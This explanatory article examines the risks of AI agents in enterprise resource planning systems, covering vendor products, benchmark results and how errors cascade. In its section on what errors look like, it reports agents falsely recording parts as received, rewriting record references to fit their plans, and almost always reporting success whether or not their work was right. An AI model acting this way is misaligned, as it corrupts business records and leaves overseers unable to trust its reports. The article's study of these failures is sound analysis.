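# Risks of AI agents in enterprise resource planning systems

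## What is an ERP system, and what do AI agents do in it?

An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system is software that manages a company's finance, purchasing, stock, production and staff records using shared data. The research firm Gartner is usually credited with coining the name in the 1990s. By then, programs first built to plan factory production had expanded to cover accounting, sales and personnel. The central part of the system is the general ledger, which records what the company owns, owes, earns and spends, using data from the other parts. The best-known suppliers include SAP, Oracle, Microsoft and Workday.

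An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. In 2026 the large ERP suppliers began selling agents that can change business records and trigger further work, whereas earlier assistants mostly answered questions. The way those records are linked determines how far an agent's mistake spreads and whether anyone can undo it. Most public information about agents in live ERP systems comes from the firms that sell them, and there is little independent evidence.

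### One purchase, from request to ledger

Suppose a pump maker buys bearings at €12 each. Overnight, its ERP system performs a planning run, a calculation that compares expected demand with stock and orders already on the way to work out what to buy or make, and by when. Production needs 600 bearings over the coming weeks. The warehouse has 150 and another 50 are due from a supplier, so the planning run creates a purchase requisition, an internal request to buy the remaining 400. A manager approves the request, and a buyer turns it into a purchase order, which goes to the supplier. Once the supplier accepts the order, the company is committed to taking the bearings and paying for them.

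When the lorry arrives, a warehouse clerk counts the bearings and enters a goods receipt, the first posting in the chain. Posting means entering a business event in the ledger or stock records as a numbered document. The supplier's invoice follows a few days later, and the system performs a three-way match, which compares the order, goods receipt and invoice on quantity and price. If the three agree within the company's tolerance, the invoice can go forward for payment. Otherwise, the system blocks it until someone has dealt with the difference. Finally, a payment run gathers the invoices that are due, takes the bank details from each supplier's record and sends a payment file to the bank.

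| Event | Document | Effect on the ledger (tax left out) |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Purchase requisition for 400 bearings | None |
| Order | Purchase order for €4,800 | None |
| Delivery | Goods receipt | Stock rises by €4,800, and so does the liability for goods without an invoice |
| Invoice | Supplier invoice | That liability falls by €4,800; the debt to the supplier rises by €4,800 |
| Payment | Payment document | The debt to the supplier and the bank balance both fall by €4,800 |

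The supplier's address and the price came from master data, so nobody had to retype them at each step. Master data are the lasting records that many transactions use, such as suppliers, bank details, materials and prices. Every payment to a supplier uses the bank account number in that supplier's record, and every planning run that involves the bearing uses the delivery time in the bearing's record.

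A posted document records a single event and carries a date that places it in an accounting period, usually a month. Once the accountants close the period, the system rejects further postings to it, so any correction has to go into a later period.

Companies also deliberately divide a purchase like this one among several people. Segregation of duties is the rule that no single person or program may request, approve and carry out the same transaction. A buyer who could also record the delivery and release the payment could, through dishonesty or carelessness, have the company pay for bearings that never arrived. ERP systems support the rule through roles, which give each user account a set of permissions, and administrators keep conflicting permissions in separate accounts. Applying the rule to programs matters more now that AI agents hold such permissions.

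### From fixed rules to agents

Companies automated parts of this sequence long before language models existed. A workflow consists of coded rules that, for example, send a requisition above €5,000 to the head of department and one below that amount straight to the buyer. In robotic process automation, a software robot works the screen as a person would, opening windows and copying fields in an order set by a programmer. Both follow the same rules every time and get stuck on cases the rules don't cover.

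Suppose the invoice for the bearings lists a price of €12.60 each, which is 5 per cent above the order price and adds €240 to the total. A workflow with a 2 per cent tolerance blocks the invoice and puts it in a clerk's queue. An agent with the right tools could open the order, search the correspondence, find the supplier's notice of a price rise and check whether the contract allows one. It could then propose that the company accept the new price, or draft a complaint. No programmer specified this sequence of steps, and the agent might follow a different one for a similar invoice the next day.

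In TechTarget's *How agentic AI can transform ERP for your business*, ERP consultant Joshua Greenbaum describes agents as the next generation of software robots, one more layer on processes that already work. This seems right about their purpose, since both exist to remove human steps from a process, but it understates how agents change supervision. Supervisors can read a robot's whole script before they switch it on. They can't review an agent's full sequence of steps in advance because the agent determines it while running.

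The link between the language model and the ledger is a tool call. A warehouse clerk tells the agent to book in the morning's bearings and attaches the delivery note. The agent's software hands the model this instruction, the note and a list of available tools with a description of each. All a language model can produce is output such as text, so when it "acts" it writes a structured request, roughly like this invented one:

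```
post_goods_receipt
    purchase_order:  4500017
    item:            10
    quantity:        400
    posting_date:    2026-11-12
```

A connecting program sends the request to the ERP system's programming interface under a user account. The ERP system then runs its ordinary checks: whether the account has permission to post goods receipts, whether the order exists with 400 pieces still outstanding, and whether November is open for postings. If everything passes, the system writes the stock document and the ledger entry and sends back a document number. The model reads the number and either finishes or makes its next call.

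All of these checks concern form and permission. If the delivery note had shown 40 bearings and the model had read 400, the system would still have accepted the posting, because the order was for 400 and the account had the right to post. A human clerk can also mistype, but has usually seen the goods and may notice the error.

### Inside the ERP system or outside it

An embedded agent comes inside the ERP product and works under the product's permissions and logs. A connected agent sits outside and acts on the ERP system through a programming interface or the screen. When Oracle launched its Fusion Agentic Applications in March, a main selling point was that the embedded agents operate entirely within the security framework of its Fusion business software, with the customer's existing approval hierarchies and permissions (Oracle, 2026). A connected agent has the advantage of working across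 e-mail, spreadsheets and several business systems, but TechTarget points out that somebody has to maintain the connectors.

| | Embedded agent | Connected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the permissions | The company's ERP administrators, through the product's own roles | ERP administrators grant the account; whoever runs the agent decides which tools it has and who may instruct it |
| Where the logs lie | In the ERP vendor's product | In two places: changes to records in the ERP system, instructions and model output on the agent's platform |
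| Who maintains the connection | The ERP vendor | The company, a contractor or the agent's supplier |

When an agent calls the ERP system from outside, the system's own log might show, for example, that a certain account posted 400 bearings at 10:14. The instruction that led to the posting is stored in a different product, if anyone kept it. For an agent that works through the screen, a change to the layout can also disrupt its work.

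During 2026 vendors made the distinction between embedded and connected agents less clear. SAP announced in October that other firms' agents could call SAP's agents through a gateway that enforces access rules, so a connected agent can pass a job to an embedded one. In July Oracle (2026) opened its agent-building studio to outside programming tools, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so that customers and partners could build their own applications under Oracle's governance. Even a fully embedded agent may rely on another firm's language model. Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026), an analyst's account of SAP's spring conference, identifies Anthropic's Claude as the primary reasoning model on SAP's platform and warns of the dependence this creates.

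The outside route may well be the more common one among SAP customers. Precisely (2026), a data-management company, surveyed SAP users with the Americas SAP Users' Group and found that 60 per cent used Microsoft Copilot alongside their SAP processes, 27 per cent used ChatGPT, and 26 per cent used Joule, SAP's own assistant. Precisely sells automation software for SAP systems, and its announcement gives no sample size. "Alongside" could also include an employee pasting a stock report into a chat window, without any agent accessing SAP records.

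### How much an agent may do alone

The most limited access a company can give an agent is read-only. For example, a controller asks which supplier invoices above €10,000 fall due this week, and the agent looks them up. Much of the enthusiasm in vendors' announcements is about this kind of work. In an October 6 release from SAP (2026), a manager at the German engineering firm Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen reports that getting business data used to take up to an hour of manual work and now takes seconds.

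An agent that is allowed to propose goes further and recommends an action, which a person then carries out. For example, it might list the customers to chase for overdue payments, most urgent first. Nestlé describes SAP's Accounts Receivable Assistant in roughly these terms.

If the agent is allowed to act after approval, it prepares the whole action, such as the order for 400 bearings, and carries it out once the buyer accepts. Although this looks similar to a proposal on the screen, the agent now needs permission to write to the records, and the buyer only accepts or rejects the order.

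An agent that may act without a person's approval could match customers' incoming payments to open invoices and post the results. People would see only the cases it cannot settle. Oracle describes its March applications as carrying routine work forward within set limits and bringing exceptions and trade-offs to a person.

The same agent may act alone on some tasks and need approval for others. Workday (2026) tells its customers that they decide which actions an agent takes by itself, which need review and where a person makes the final call. SAP also lets the customer set the degree of autonomy. Nobody can therefore infer an agent's powers from its brand name. Workday calls its newest agents autopilots, for example, but the jobs it describes are mostly watching and reporting. It says the payroll agent will spot missing pay data before a payroll run, the accounting agent will keep testing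 financial information and the deployment agent will flag useful features. An error in these jobs causes damage only if a person or another program acts on the report.

### What the vendors sell

TechTarget observes that the four big suppliers pitch their agents in nearly identical language. Their pitch is that the ERP system used to record what happened and will now decide what work to do and then do it. The suppliers have packaged this idea differently.

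At its Sapphire conference in May 2026, SAP (2026) presented more than 50 Joule assistants for finance, supply chain, purchasing, personnel and customer service under the name "autonomous enterprise". These assistants direct a subset of over 200 specialised agents. One assistant, the Autonomous Close Assistant, automates journal entries, reconciliation and error resolution at the end of an accounting period, which means it can write to the ledger. A new interface, Joule Work, lets employees describe the result they want instead of filling in screens.

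By October, SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, had said in a company release that the autonomous enterprise had arrived. According to the same release, Joule Work was just starting to roll out to customers, and a select group was already using it. Some of the customers in the release sound more tentative than Klein. Novartis had recently launched a pilot of a sourcing assistant, the food maker Morgan Foods was "putting the pieces in place", and CONA Services looked forward to testing Joule in greater depth.

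Three weeks later SAP (2026) announced more tools for developers at its TechEd conference. Its technology chief, Philipp Herzig, declared the entire platform generally available there, according to ITWeb's *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic*. General availability means that customers can get the product, but it doesn't show how many use it or for what.

Oracle sells its agents in teams, with each team packaged as an application for one business objective. It launched 22 of these applications in March. In April Oracle (2026) listed 12 for finance and supply chain, including one that helps to settle claims and one that handles holds, cancellations and returns on sales orders. The debt-collection and product-sourcing applications appear in both lists, so the combined total is less than 34. In late October Oracle announced 25 applications on a new software base, Fusion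 Claw, which it built for longer jobs in which the agents keep revising their plans. Oracle describes these applications as more autonomous, but several do not act on their own. The payroll application compares current pay with earlier periods and prepares follow-up actions for approval. The supply application proposes how to share scarce materials among competing orders, and planners review the result. The ledger application investigates anomalies in large volumes of entries and can also act on them, but only with authorisation.

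Microsoft, which sells its ERP software as Dynamics 365, makes the same general pitch. It also competes to supervise other firms' agents. Forrester notes that in May Microsoft launched a governance product called Agent 365, shortly before SAP presented a similar hub. Unlike the other three, if Precisely's figures are roughly right, Microsoft already has its Copilot in the hands of many people who work in a competitor's ERP system.

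Workday began with personnel and payroll software and has extended into finance. In October 2026 it announced autopilots for hiring, payroll, accounting and compliance, but at launch customers could use only the hiring agent's autopilot, through an early-adopter programme. ITPro's *Workday is moving like a start-up to compete in the AI* reports that Workday's executives count 17 agentic services developed in twelve months, and that the platform they run on handled more than 1.4 trillion transactions in the previous year. Workday has also agreed to buy C1.ai, a start-up that manages the identities and access rights of people and agents, as Whiting (2026) reports in *Workday Launches AI Agent Deluge, Acquires Agentic Identity Startup*.

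### What customers run

The rollout is more modest than vendors have made it sound. Forrester found in the spring that most of SAP's 224 agents and 51 assistants were spread across general release, early-adopter programmes and preview. It judged the vision credible but the execution partial. Customers on SAP's main cloud-migration contract will have three of the 51 assistants activated within their first year.

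The Precisely survey, published in November, gives the most direct figure. Only 3 per cent of respondents reported fully automated processes driven by AI, while 46 per cent used AI across a mix of automated and human-assisted tasks. Despite the doubts about the sample, a gap this large probably reflects a real difference. Among these SAP customers, AI that runs a process without people was rare in late 2026.

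One obstacle is that SAP designed its autonomous enterprise for the cloud, and many of its customers have yet to move there. In a survey by the SAP user groups of Germany, Austria and Switzerland, reported in inside-it.ch's *SAP-Fachkräfte nicht bereit für die KI-Zukunft*, 48 per cent of the German-speaking group's members said their firm ran SAP mainly on its own premises, 39 per cent had a mixture, and 11 per cent were mainly in the cloud. Constellation Research's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) also treats the move to the cloud as a precondition for SAP's AI products. However, SAP now gives customers who commit to moving most of their systems access to selected AI functions in the meantime.

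In the same German-language survey, 39 per cent of members said that they used AI tools every day for SAP-related tasks. Asked where automation would have the most effect, 66 per cent named writing or optimising code and 45 per cent named documentation. These tasks involve the ERP system's software, while people still handle the company's orders and payments, which explains how daily AI use can coexist with the slow uptake of agents. French-speaking SAP users seem even less engaged. According to LeMagIT's *SAP et l'IA* (2026), few of them are starting AI projects inside their ERP system, and many know little of what SAP offers.

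All of these figures concern SAP, so they do not show how far customers of Oracle, Microsoft or Workday have gone with agents. They could also soon be out of date. SAP has made the software that runs its agents free until the end of 2026, which encourages customers to experiment. Forrester warns that SAP has not disclosed what it will charge after that, so some of those experiments may end with the free period.

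The claimed benefits are mainly savings of time and money, and the figures come from the vendors. SAP reports productivity gains of 20 per cent in finance, personnel and purchasing among its own 110,000 employees, and says that early users of its trade assistant cut the effort of classifying goods for customs by up to half. It does not explain how it measured either figure. SAP also says its Autonomous Close Assistant can shorten the financial close from weeks to days, but does not name a company that has done this. Oracle promises faster cash collection, cheaper sourcing and fewer payroll problems, but gives no figures.

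Independent analysts also see uses for agents, including more modest ones such as drafting reports, which doesn't change the ledger. Brian Sommer, who runs the ERP consultancy TechVentive, told TechTarget that his clients are excited by the idea of getting a full set of financial statements, with notes and a briefing book for the board, from a single request. They would accept an imperfect draft if it saved their staff hundreds of hours.

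Greenbaum doubts that agents will soon go much beyond such bounded work, because they lack knowledge of how a particular business runs. He cites a manufacturer with 14 ERP systems, all for the same product, and 4,000 suppliers who each have their own number for the same part. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research expects adoption to be very fast regardless. He argues that every finance chief worried the first time software closed the books and then got used to it.

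## How often do agents get business work wrong?

There seems to be no reliable public error rate for AI agents in live ERP systems. The best evidence comes from tests in which researchers install real ERP software, fill it with an invented company's records and give an agent tasks. In the most demanding test, agents followed every rule in about a quarter of their attempts, and the best combination of model and method did so in 59 per cent. On shorter jobs, the best agents succeed about four times in five. Both results are well below what a company would want before letting an agent post to its ledger unsupervised.

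### Tests on real ERP software

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, May 2026) introduced ERP-Bench, a test made up of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used open-source ERP system. Ten experienced ERP practitioners helped design the tasks. For each task, one program calculates the best possible answer, and another inspects the records the agent leaves behind.

In one of the easy tasks, four customers have ordered 32 sound-absorbing panels in total, due in six to eight days, and the warehouse holds 27. Four suppliers' offers are on file. Two are cheap but would arrive too late, in 12 and 18 days. The fastest costs $380.63 a panel, which leaves a margin of 14 per cent, below the 28.7 per cent that company policy requires. The remaining offer costs $278.72 a panel and arrives in six days, but the minimum order is 11, so the agent has to buy 11 panels to cover a shortage of five.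 It must also enter four sales orders at list price, note on the purchase order which sales it is for and leave everyone else's records unchanged.

Across 15,000 attempts, agents met all the stated requirements in 25.9 per cent and found the best possible answer in 17.4 per cent. These averages combine results from strong and weak models and from three ways of working. Some agents wrote code that called Odoo's programming interface, some operated its web pages through a text description of each page, and some worked from screenshots with a simulated mouse and keyboard.

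| Attempts that met every requirement | Code | Web page as text | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 12.7% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.5% | 40.1% | 34.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.7% | 2.8% | 0% (related model, stopped early) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.4% | 1.7% | 0% (stopped early) |

GPT-5.5 did best of all when it wrote code but failed about nine times in ten when it worked from screenshots. A company can therefore learn little from a model's score about how the same model will do on a different connection to the same ERP system.

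Measured success rates also depend on how researchers count attempts. GPT-5.5, writing code, solved a task on a single attempt 43.4 per cent of the time, but it solved 73.0 per cent of tasks at least once in five attempts. The higher figure is useful for judging what a model can do, but the single-attempt figure is more relevant to a live system, where the first attempt may already have sent a purchase order to a supplier.

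Rana and Ivanov found that agents that stayed within the rules usually made good decisions, and their plans scored an average of 93.4 out of 100 for quality. Most problems came from agents breaking explicit requirements, such as by ordering parts that would arrive after the customer's deadline. This is moderately encouraging because ordinary software can check a delivery date or a minimum order quantity before the agent's action takes effect, whereas poor commercial judgement would be harder to catch.

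The scoring was strict, because an attempt failed if it missed a single requirement. Easy tasks had about 56 checks on average and hard ones about 123. Some of these failures would do a real company little harm. On the other hand, the instructions were more explicit about goals and limits than most managers are, and the tasks left out negotiation and unwritten company habits. Models released since May would probably score higher.

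Agents did better in a test on ERPNext, another open-source ERP system. Researchers at the business-software company ServiceNow gave them 207 tasks, ranging from simple look-ups to multi-step work such as finding and updating all records that meet a condition (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*). Success rates ranged from 55.6 to 81.6 per cent, depending on the model and how it accessed the system. Claude Opus 4.6, working through web pages, had the highest rate but still failed about 38 tasks. Using web pages did not hinder agents much in this test, perhaps because the tasks required less form-filling than the planning tasks in Odoo.

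Success rates like these don't distinguish between an agent that gives up and one that posts the wrong document. When an agent gives up, a clerk has to do the work, but when it posts the wrong document, someone has to find the error first. Bechard and colleagues describe an agent that had to order an iPad but had no tool for placing orders, so it opened a support ticket and the order never went through. Agents with ready-made tools did worst overall in their tests, largely because the tools didn't cover the work. A cautious company may find it acceptable for an agent to fail because it lacks the right tool.

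### Closing the books

Accounting tests measure ledger work more directly. The best-known, AccountingBench from the New York firm Penrose, gave models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books month by month, and their results were compared with a certified public accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of the accountant's after the first month.

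A one per cent error would be a serious discrepancy in a ledger. On a bank balance of €2 million it comes to €20,000, and the accountant needs to know which transactions are missing or wrong. A balance can also look nearly right because two large errors offset each other. Each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance, so an error that nobody corrects stays in the books. Penrose's good result, from 2025, applied only to the first close.

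DualEntry, which sells accounting software, ran a broader test of 101 shorter tasks on 19 models. The best model scored 77.3 per cent, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* reports a top score of 66.0 per cent in another run, and the company's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* reports a higher top score, though still below 85 per cent. DualEntry concludes that models need controls in the surrounding system, a conclusion that could also help it sell its software.

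The breakdown by type of work is more informative than the totals. ERP News reports that models scored above 90 per cent in classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but did much worse on the month-end close. DualEntry uses only 12 or 13 questions for each type of work, so one more wrong answer lowers a score by about eight points. The pattern is still plausible. A model can classify a payment for printer paper using the payment and the list of accounts, but to close a month it has to find what is missing, such as an electricity bill that hasn't arrived, and estimate the amount.

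### Hidden rules and business games

ERP systems contain many rules that users never see, which is one reason a wrong action can spread. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with such rules in a ServiceNow installation. ServiceNow manages IT support, equipment and similar services. It isn't an ERP system, but it has the same sort of linked records. The installation had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows that changed other records in the background.

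The researchers set 50 tasks with an average of 13 steps. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude models reached the stated goal in 22 to 38 per cent of them, but did so without breaking any constraints in only 2 to 8 per cent, or one to four tasks. The sample is small and the experts designed the constraints to catch agents out, but the drop is large enough to show that checking only whether the requested change was made can be misleading.

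*ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as managers of a simulated cereal manufacturer for six rounds of 30 simulated days. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the Odoo test. The agents set prices, bought materials, planned production and managed cash. Whenever a decision was impossible, the simulator skipped or repaired it and continued.

Its logs contain more than 4,500 such interventions over 1,200 company runs. More than four-fifths were production orders that the factory could not carry out, for example because it lacked machine time or materials. These orders can result from an ambitious production plan rather than a misunderstanding, so they should not all be counted as errors. Another 275 times, however, the simulator had to substitute a decision, which suggests that the agent's output was unusable.

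Zhang and colleagues also tested each model against companies that followed fixed rules, and tested the six models against each other. DeepSeek's model did best against the rule-following companies, and Google's Gemini did best when the models competed with each other. The same model won in both settings in only 21 of 100 scenarios. This matters when choosing an agent by its ranking, because the order may change with the business conditions.

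Two other simulations had similar results, though neither involved ERP records. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested eleven models on allocating a company's resources over a long period. Few survived to the end, larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones, and human experts did better than the models. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) tested four models and nine agent designs on consulting cases, stock control and project planning, and found no design that was reliable across all these tasks.

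People often mention two older tests of business agents. Salesforce's CRMArena-Pro uses customer records, but Gupta and colleagues point out that its agents only read them, so a mistake produces a wrong answer without changing the database. Carnegie Mellon's TheAgentCompany, from 2024, simulates a whole workplace with 175 tasks. Its original scores are only of historical interest because companies have since replaced the models tested.

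### What the errors look like

Suppose a supplier called Nordlager has two records in the ERP system, one for its German branch and one for its Polish branch. A person might call either of them "Nordlager", but the system needs the right supplier number. Gupta and colleagues found that, among errors in which models lost track of which record was which, 73.5 per cent were mix-ups between readable names and unique identifiers. In purchasing, this mistake could send an order, and later a payment, to the wrong legal entity.

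An agent may also understand a rule and apply it badly. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) told an agent in Odoo to buy only from American suppliers. Each supplier's record had a country field, but the agent wrote code that looked for words such as "American", "Northern" and "Catalyst" in the supplier's name. The code ran without an error, so nothing alerted the agent to the problem.

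In another task, the agent had to write off circuit boards with water damage. It assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge, looked for a storage location with that name and found none. It then assumed the boards had already been thrown away. The boards were actually in the main warehouse with everything else. In a real company, the planning run would keep counting them as usable stock.

Some errors come from agents changing records to fit their plans. In the Odoo test by Rana and Ivanov, one agent correctly worked out that the company needed 64 more units, but scheduled production before the parts could arrive. It then recorded the parts as received. When the production orders proved invalid, it cancelled and replaced them, kept the old purchase orders and edited their references to point to the new production orders. At a real company, the records would then have shown parts in stock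 that were still with the supplier.

The accounting equivalent is a forced reconciliation. If the ledger shows €240 more than the bank statement, an agent can make the balances match by posting €240 to bank charges. This removes the difference from the report, along with the clue that would have led an accountant to its cause. Human bookkeepers do this too, and auditors look for it.

Agents also do unnecessary work. GPT-5.5, working from screenshots, correctly determined that existing stock covered the only order it should accept, but created a purchase order anyway. It wrote in its notes, "This is not strictly necessary, but being explicit is important." A reviewer who saw only its analysis would have approved, because the analysis was correct.

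The most troublesome finding for supervisors is that Ivanov and colleagues' agent almost always reported success, whether its result was right or wrong. They tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The Claude agent scored above 80 per cent on ten easy tasks. Its results fell sharply as the tasks became harder, but it still almost always reported success.

They attribute this to the feedback the agent gets. A misspelt field name produces an error message, which agents are often good at recovering from. A purchase from a forbidden supplier produces a document number, just like a permitted one. The agent therefore gets confirmation from the ERP system's checks on form and permission that its code works, and it reports that the job is done.

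*World of Workflows* offers some support for this explanation. When Gupta and colleagues showed the agents a log of every database change, the agents completed 14–30 per cent of tasks without breaking a constraint, up from 2–8 per cent. But most attempts still failed with the log, so a lack of information can't be the whole problem.

### Why long tasks fail more often

An agent can look dependable in a demonstration and then struggle with a month-end close because the probability of completing a task correctly falls as the number of steps grows. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n steps succeed is p^n.

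| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

If every step must be right and errors are independent, an agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right would fail a 50-step job about four times in ten. The best agent in *World of Workflows* reached the goal in 38 per cent of tasks, which averaged 13 steps. On the same assumptions, that corresponds to getting about 93 per cent of individual steps right, a rate many people would consider good for a single step.

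Real steps influence one another, which can raise or lower the true success rate. The rate is higher when the agent notices a mistake and repairs it, and it may also be higher when errors cluster. Suppose one supplier in a hundred has a misleading record, and the agent gets every step wrong for that supplier and every step right for the rest. The average step still succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but 99 per cent of 20-step jobs now succeed too, compared with 82 per cent if errors were independent. However, every job for that supplier fails, and running the agent again, or asking a second copy of the same model to check, may repeat the error.

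The true success rate over a long task is lower when an early mistake makes later steps harder. An agent that has created the wrong production order, for example, must then choose parts and dates based on it. Long tasks also fill the model's working text with old results, and the agent may stop applying a rule it was given at the start. In Ivanov and colleagues' tests, agents looked up margin and delivery rules correctly and then ignored them. A per-step success rate measured on short, clean tasks would overstate how well such an agent does over 50 steps.

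The same issue affects the most widely cited measure of progress in AI agents, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter. Even 80 per cent is far too low for a ledger, since one posting in five would be wrong.

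A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. If a model had a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours and a constant chance of failure per minute of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about three hours and ten minutes. Its 99 per cent horizon would be just under nine minutes, and its 99.9 per cent horizon less than a minute. A company that needed 99 per cent reliability therefore couldn't trust the model with ten minutes of bookkeeping, even if it had read that agents can now do ten-hour jobs. These figures are only an illustration, because METR fits its own curve to the results and mostly uses software tasks.

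Progress helps because all the horizons grow together in this simplified model. But for the ten-hour job to succeed 99 times in 100, the 50 per cent horizon would have to grow 69-fold, which takes about six doublings. Doublings have come quickly in recent years, so agents could still become reliable enough. However, a finance department shouldn't remove a check just because agents' capability is reported to have doubled.

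The number of transactions matters as well as the number of steps. A company that processes 20,000 invoices a month would have 200 errors at 99 per cent accuracy and 20 at 99.9 per cent. Whether the company can tolerate these errors depends on how large they are and how many it catches before payment.

### How often people get it wrong

These figures mean little without a human baseline, and people also make many mistakes in this work. Trustmi, which sells software to prevent payment fraud and errors, says it stopped errors in $5 billion of $240 billion in payments over a year, or $1 in every $48 (Bacudo, 2026, *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*). Duplicate invoices and payments made up about half of the $5 billion, and data-entry mistakes and wrong currencies made up a fifth each.

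This is about 2 per cent, but it is not comparable to a test score and does not show that people are 98 per cent accurate. Trustmi measured the value of payments rather than their number, so a few very large invoices could move the result. The errors also came from a process in which people and existing software worked together. Trustmi earns money by finding such errors, and its figure covers only customers that chose to buy its product.

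A separate Trustmi review of a year of ERP records at one global company found about 85 probable duplicate invoices. The company had paid both copies in 59 cases, at a cost of roughly $560,000, though it may have recovered some of this later. Eight in ten of those cases had passed through the normal process of matching the invoice to a purchase order. Often the second copy had a slightly different invoice number, with an added letter or a revision mark, so the system treated it as a new invoice.

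This evidence comes from a live ERP system, and it gives reason to doubt that existing controls would catch every mistake an agent makes. If a clerk can get a duplicate invoice past the matching process by adding a letter to the invoice number, an agent can too. But an agent might also notice that two invoices for the same amount arrived from the same supplier in the same week.

On narrow tasks, models may already be better than people. *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, from the accounting-software company Digits, reports that frontier models outperformed outsourced accountants at classifying 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers, but Digits had an interest in the result because it included its own product in the comparison. The test covered only classification, and the result fits DualEntry's finding that models are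 strongest at this work.

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of agents and experienced clerks on the same long ERP tasks. Rana and Ivanov had practitioners design and review their tasks, but they measured agents against a calculated best answer that many clerks would also miss. Until someone runs such a comparison, it is fair to say that agents often fail long tasks, but much less clear how many more errors they make than the people they would replace.

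### Errors outside the laboratory

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the data-security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm with no attacker involved. The cases concern company AI systems in general, so the total isn't a count of ERP errors. It also can't give an error rate, because the collection doesn't include the number of times agents were used. Cyera sells tools for monitoring agents and has a commercial reason to publicise such cases.

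None of the agent errors described above occurred in a company's live ledger, and Cyera's total does not show that an agent has corrupted one. Agents may have had few chances to do so, since hardly any of the SAP customers in Precisely's survey let AI run a process by itself. Such errors can also easily stay hidden, so the lack of well-known cases is weak evidence that the technology is safe.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend heavily on news reports, and a wrong posting rarely makes news. If an accountant finds the error before the month closes, the company corrects it and no outsider needs to know. Laws often require firms to disclose leaks of personal data, but they would not normally require a firm to disclose an unnecessary order for bearings. A firm may also prefer not to tell customers, auditors or competitors that it let an agent buy the wrong parts.

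Even inside the company, people may not recognise the agent as the cause of an error. If a buyer accepted the agent's proposal, the records show an order by the buyer. If the agent shared an account with other users, the ERP log alone may not identify it. An accountant who corrects the agent's posting six weeks later could reasonably assume it was a typing mistake.

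## How does one wrong action spread through a business?

A cascade is a chain in which one wrong record or action causes further wrong actions in other processes. An AI agent's error can start a cascade in four ways. The agent may change master data that many transactions use. It may trigger automatic jobs, such as a planning run or a payment run. Another agent may use its output without checking it. The original agent may also repeat a payment because it received no confirmation that the first attempt had worked. Researchers have tested versions of these failures in simulations, but there seem to be no public measurements of how far agents' errors spread in a live ERP system.

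### Forty orders from one wrong number

Suppose a manufacturer buys 40 materials in cases of 12 units. It needs 2,400 units of each, and a case costs €60. The ERP system uses the pack size in each material's record to convert units into cases. While updating these records from the suppliers' new price lists, an agent mistakes the minimum order of one case for the number of units in a case, and changes the pack size of all 40 materials from 12 to 1.

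That night the planning run works out how much to buy:

| Pack size | Cases for 2,400 units | Cost of each order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 200 | €12,000 |
| 1 (wrong) | 2,400 | €144,000 |

The company lets the system release orders of up to €150,000 automatically, so all 40 go through. Together they cost €5.76 million, which is €5.28 million more than the €480,000 that would have covered the need. If each material had needed 2,600 units, each order would have cost €156,000 and a buyer would have had to approve it.

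Every step looks valid to the system:

| Step | What the system checks | Why the error passes |
|---|---|---|
| Change of pack size | The account's permission and the format of the number | The agent may edit the record, and some materials really do come singly |
| Planning run | Whether the order covers the need | 2,400 cases of one unit would cover it exactly |
| Price check | The agreed price per case | It is still €60 |
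| Release | The value of each order | €144,000 is below the limit |
| Goods receipt | The quantity ordered | The supplier delivers 2,400 cases, and the clerk counts 2,400 |
| Three-way match | Order, receipt and invoice | All three show 2,400 cases at €60 |

An ordinary price check misses the error because the price per case is correct. A check on the price per unit would have found it, since the system now shows €60 for a unit that cost €5 last time. A rule that held any order above three times the usual quantity would have stopped all 40, but it would also delay a genuine large order before a product launch. A check on total spending would have shown that one night's orders cost twelve times what they should, even though no single order broke the limit.

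Suppose the warehouse manager runs out of space, asks why, and someone finds the wrong pack size. By then the orders have reached different stages:

| Stage | Orders | Value | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent | 10 | €1.44 million | €1.32 million |
| Supplier has confirmed | 15 | €2.16 million | €1.98 million |
| Goods received but unpaid | 10 | €1.44 million | €1.32 million |
| Goods received and paid | 5 | €0.72 million | €0.66 million |
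| Total | 40 | €5.76 million | €5.28 million |

What the company can still undo depends on the stage of each order. Correcting the pack size only helps with future ones.

The error has also entered the stock records. Each delivery of 2,400 cases contains 28,800 units, but the system counts one unit per case and records 2,400. Once production has used 2,400 units, the system will show no stock while 26,400 units are still on the shelves, and the next planning run may order more. If the company values stock at its purchase price, the books will show each unit at €60 instead of €5. A sales manager who sets prices from these costs would charge customers too much.

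### Shared records and automatic jobs

The same mistake in a single purchase order would have caused an excess of €132,000. The actual excess was 40 times as large because the agent put the mistake in 40 lasting records. Every later planning run would have used those records again.

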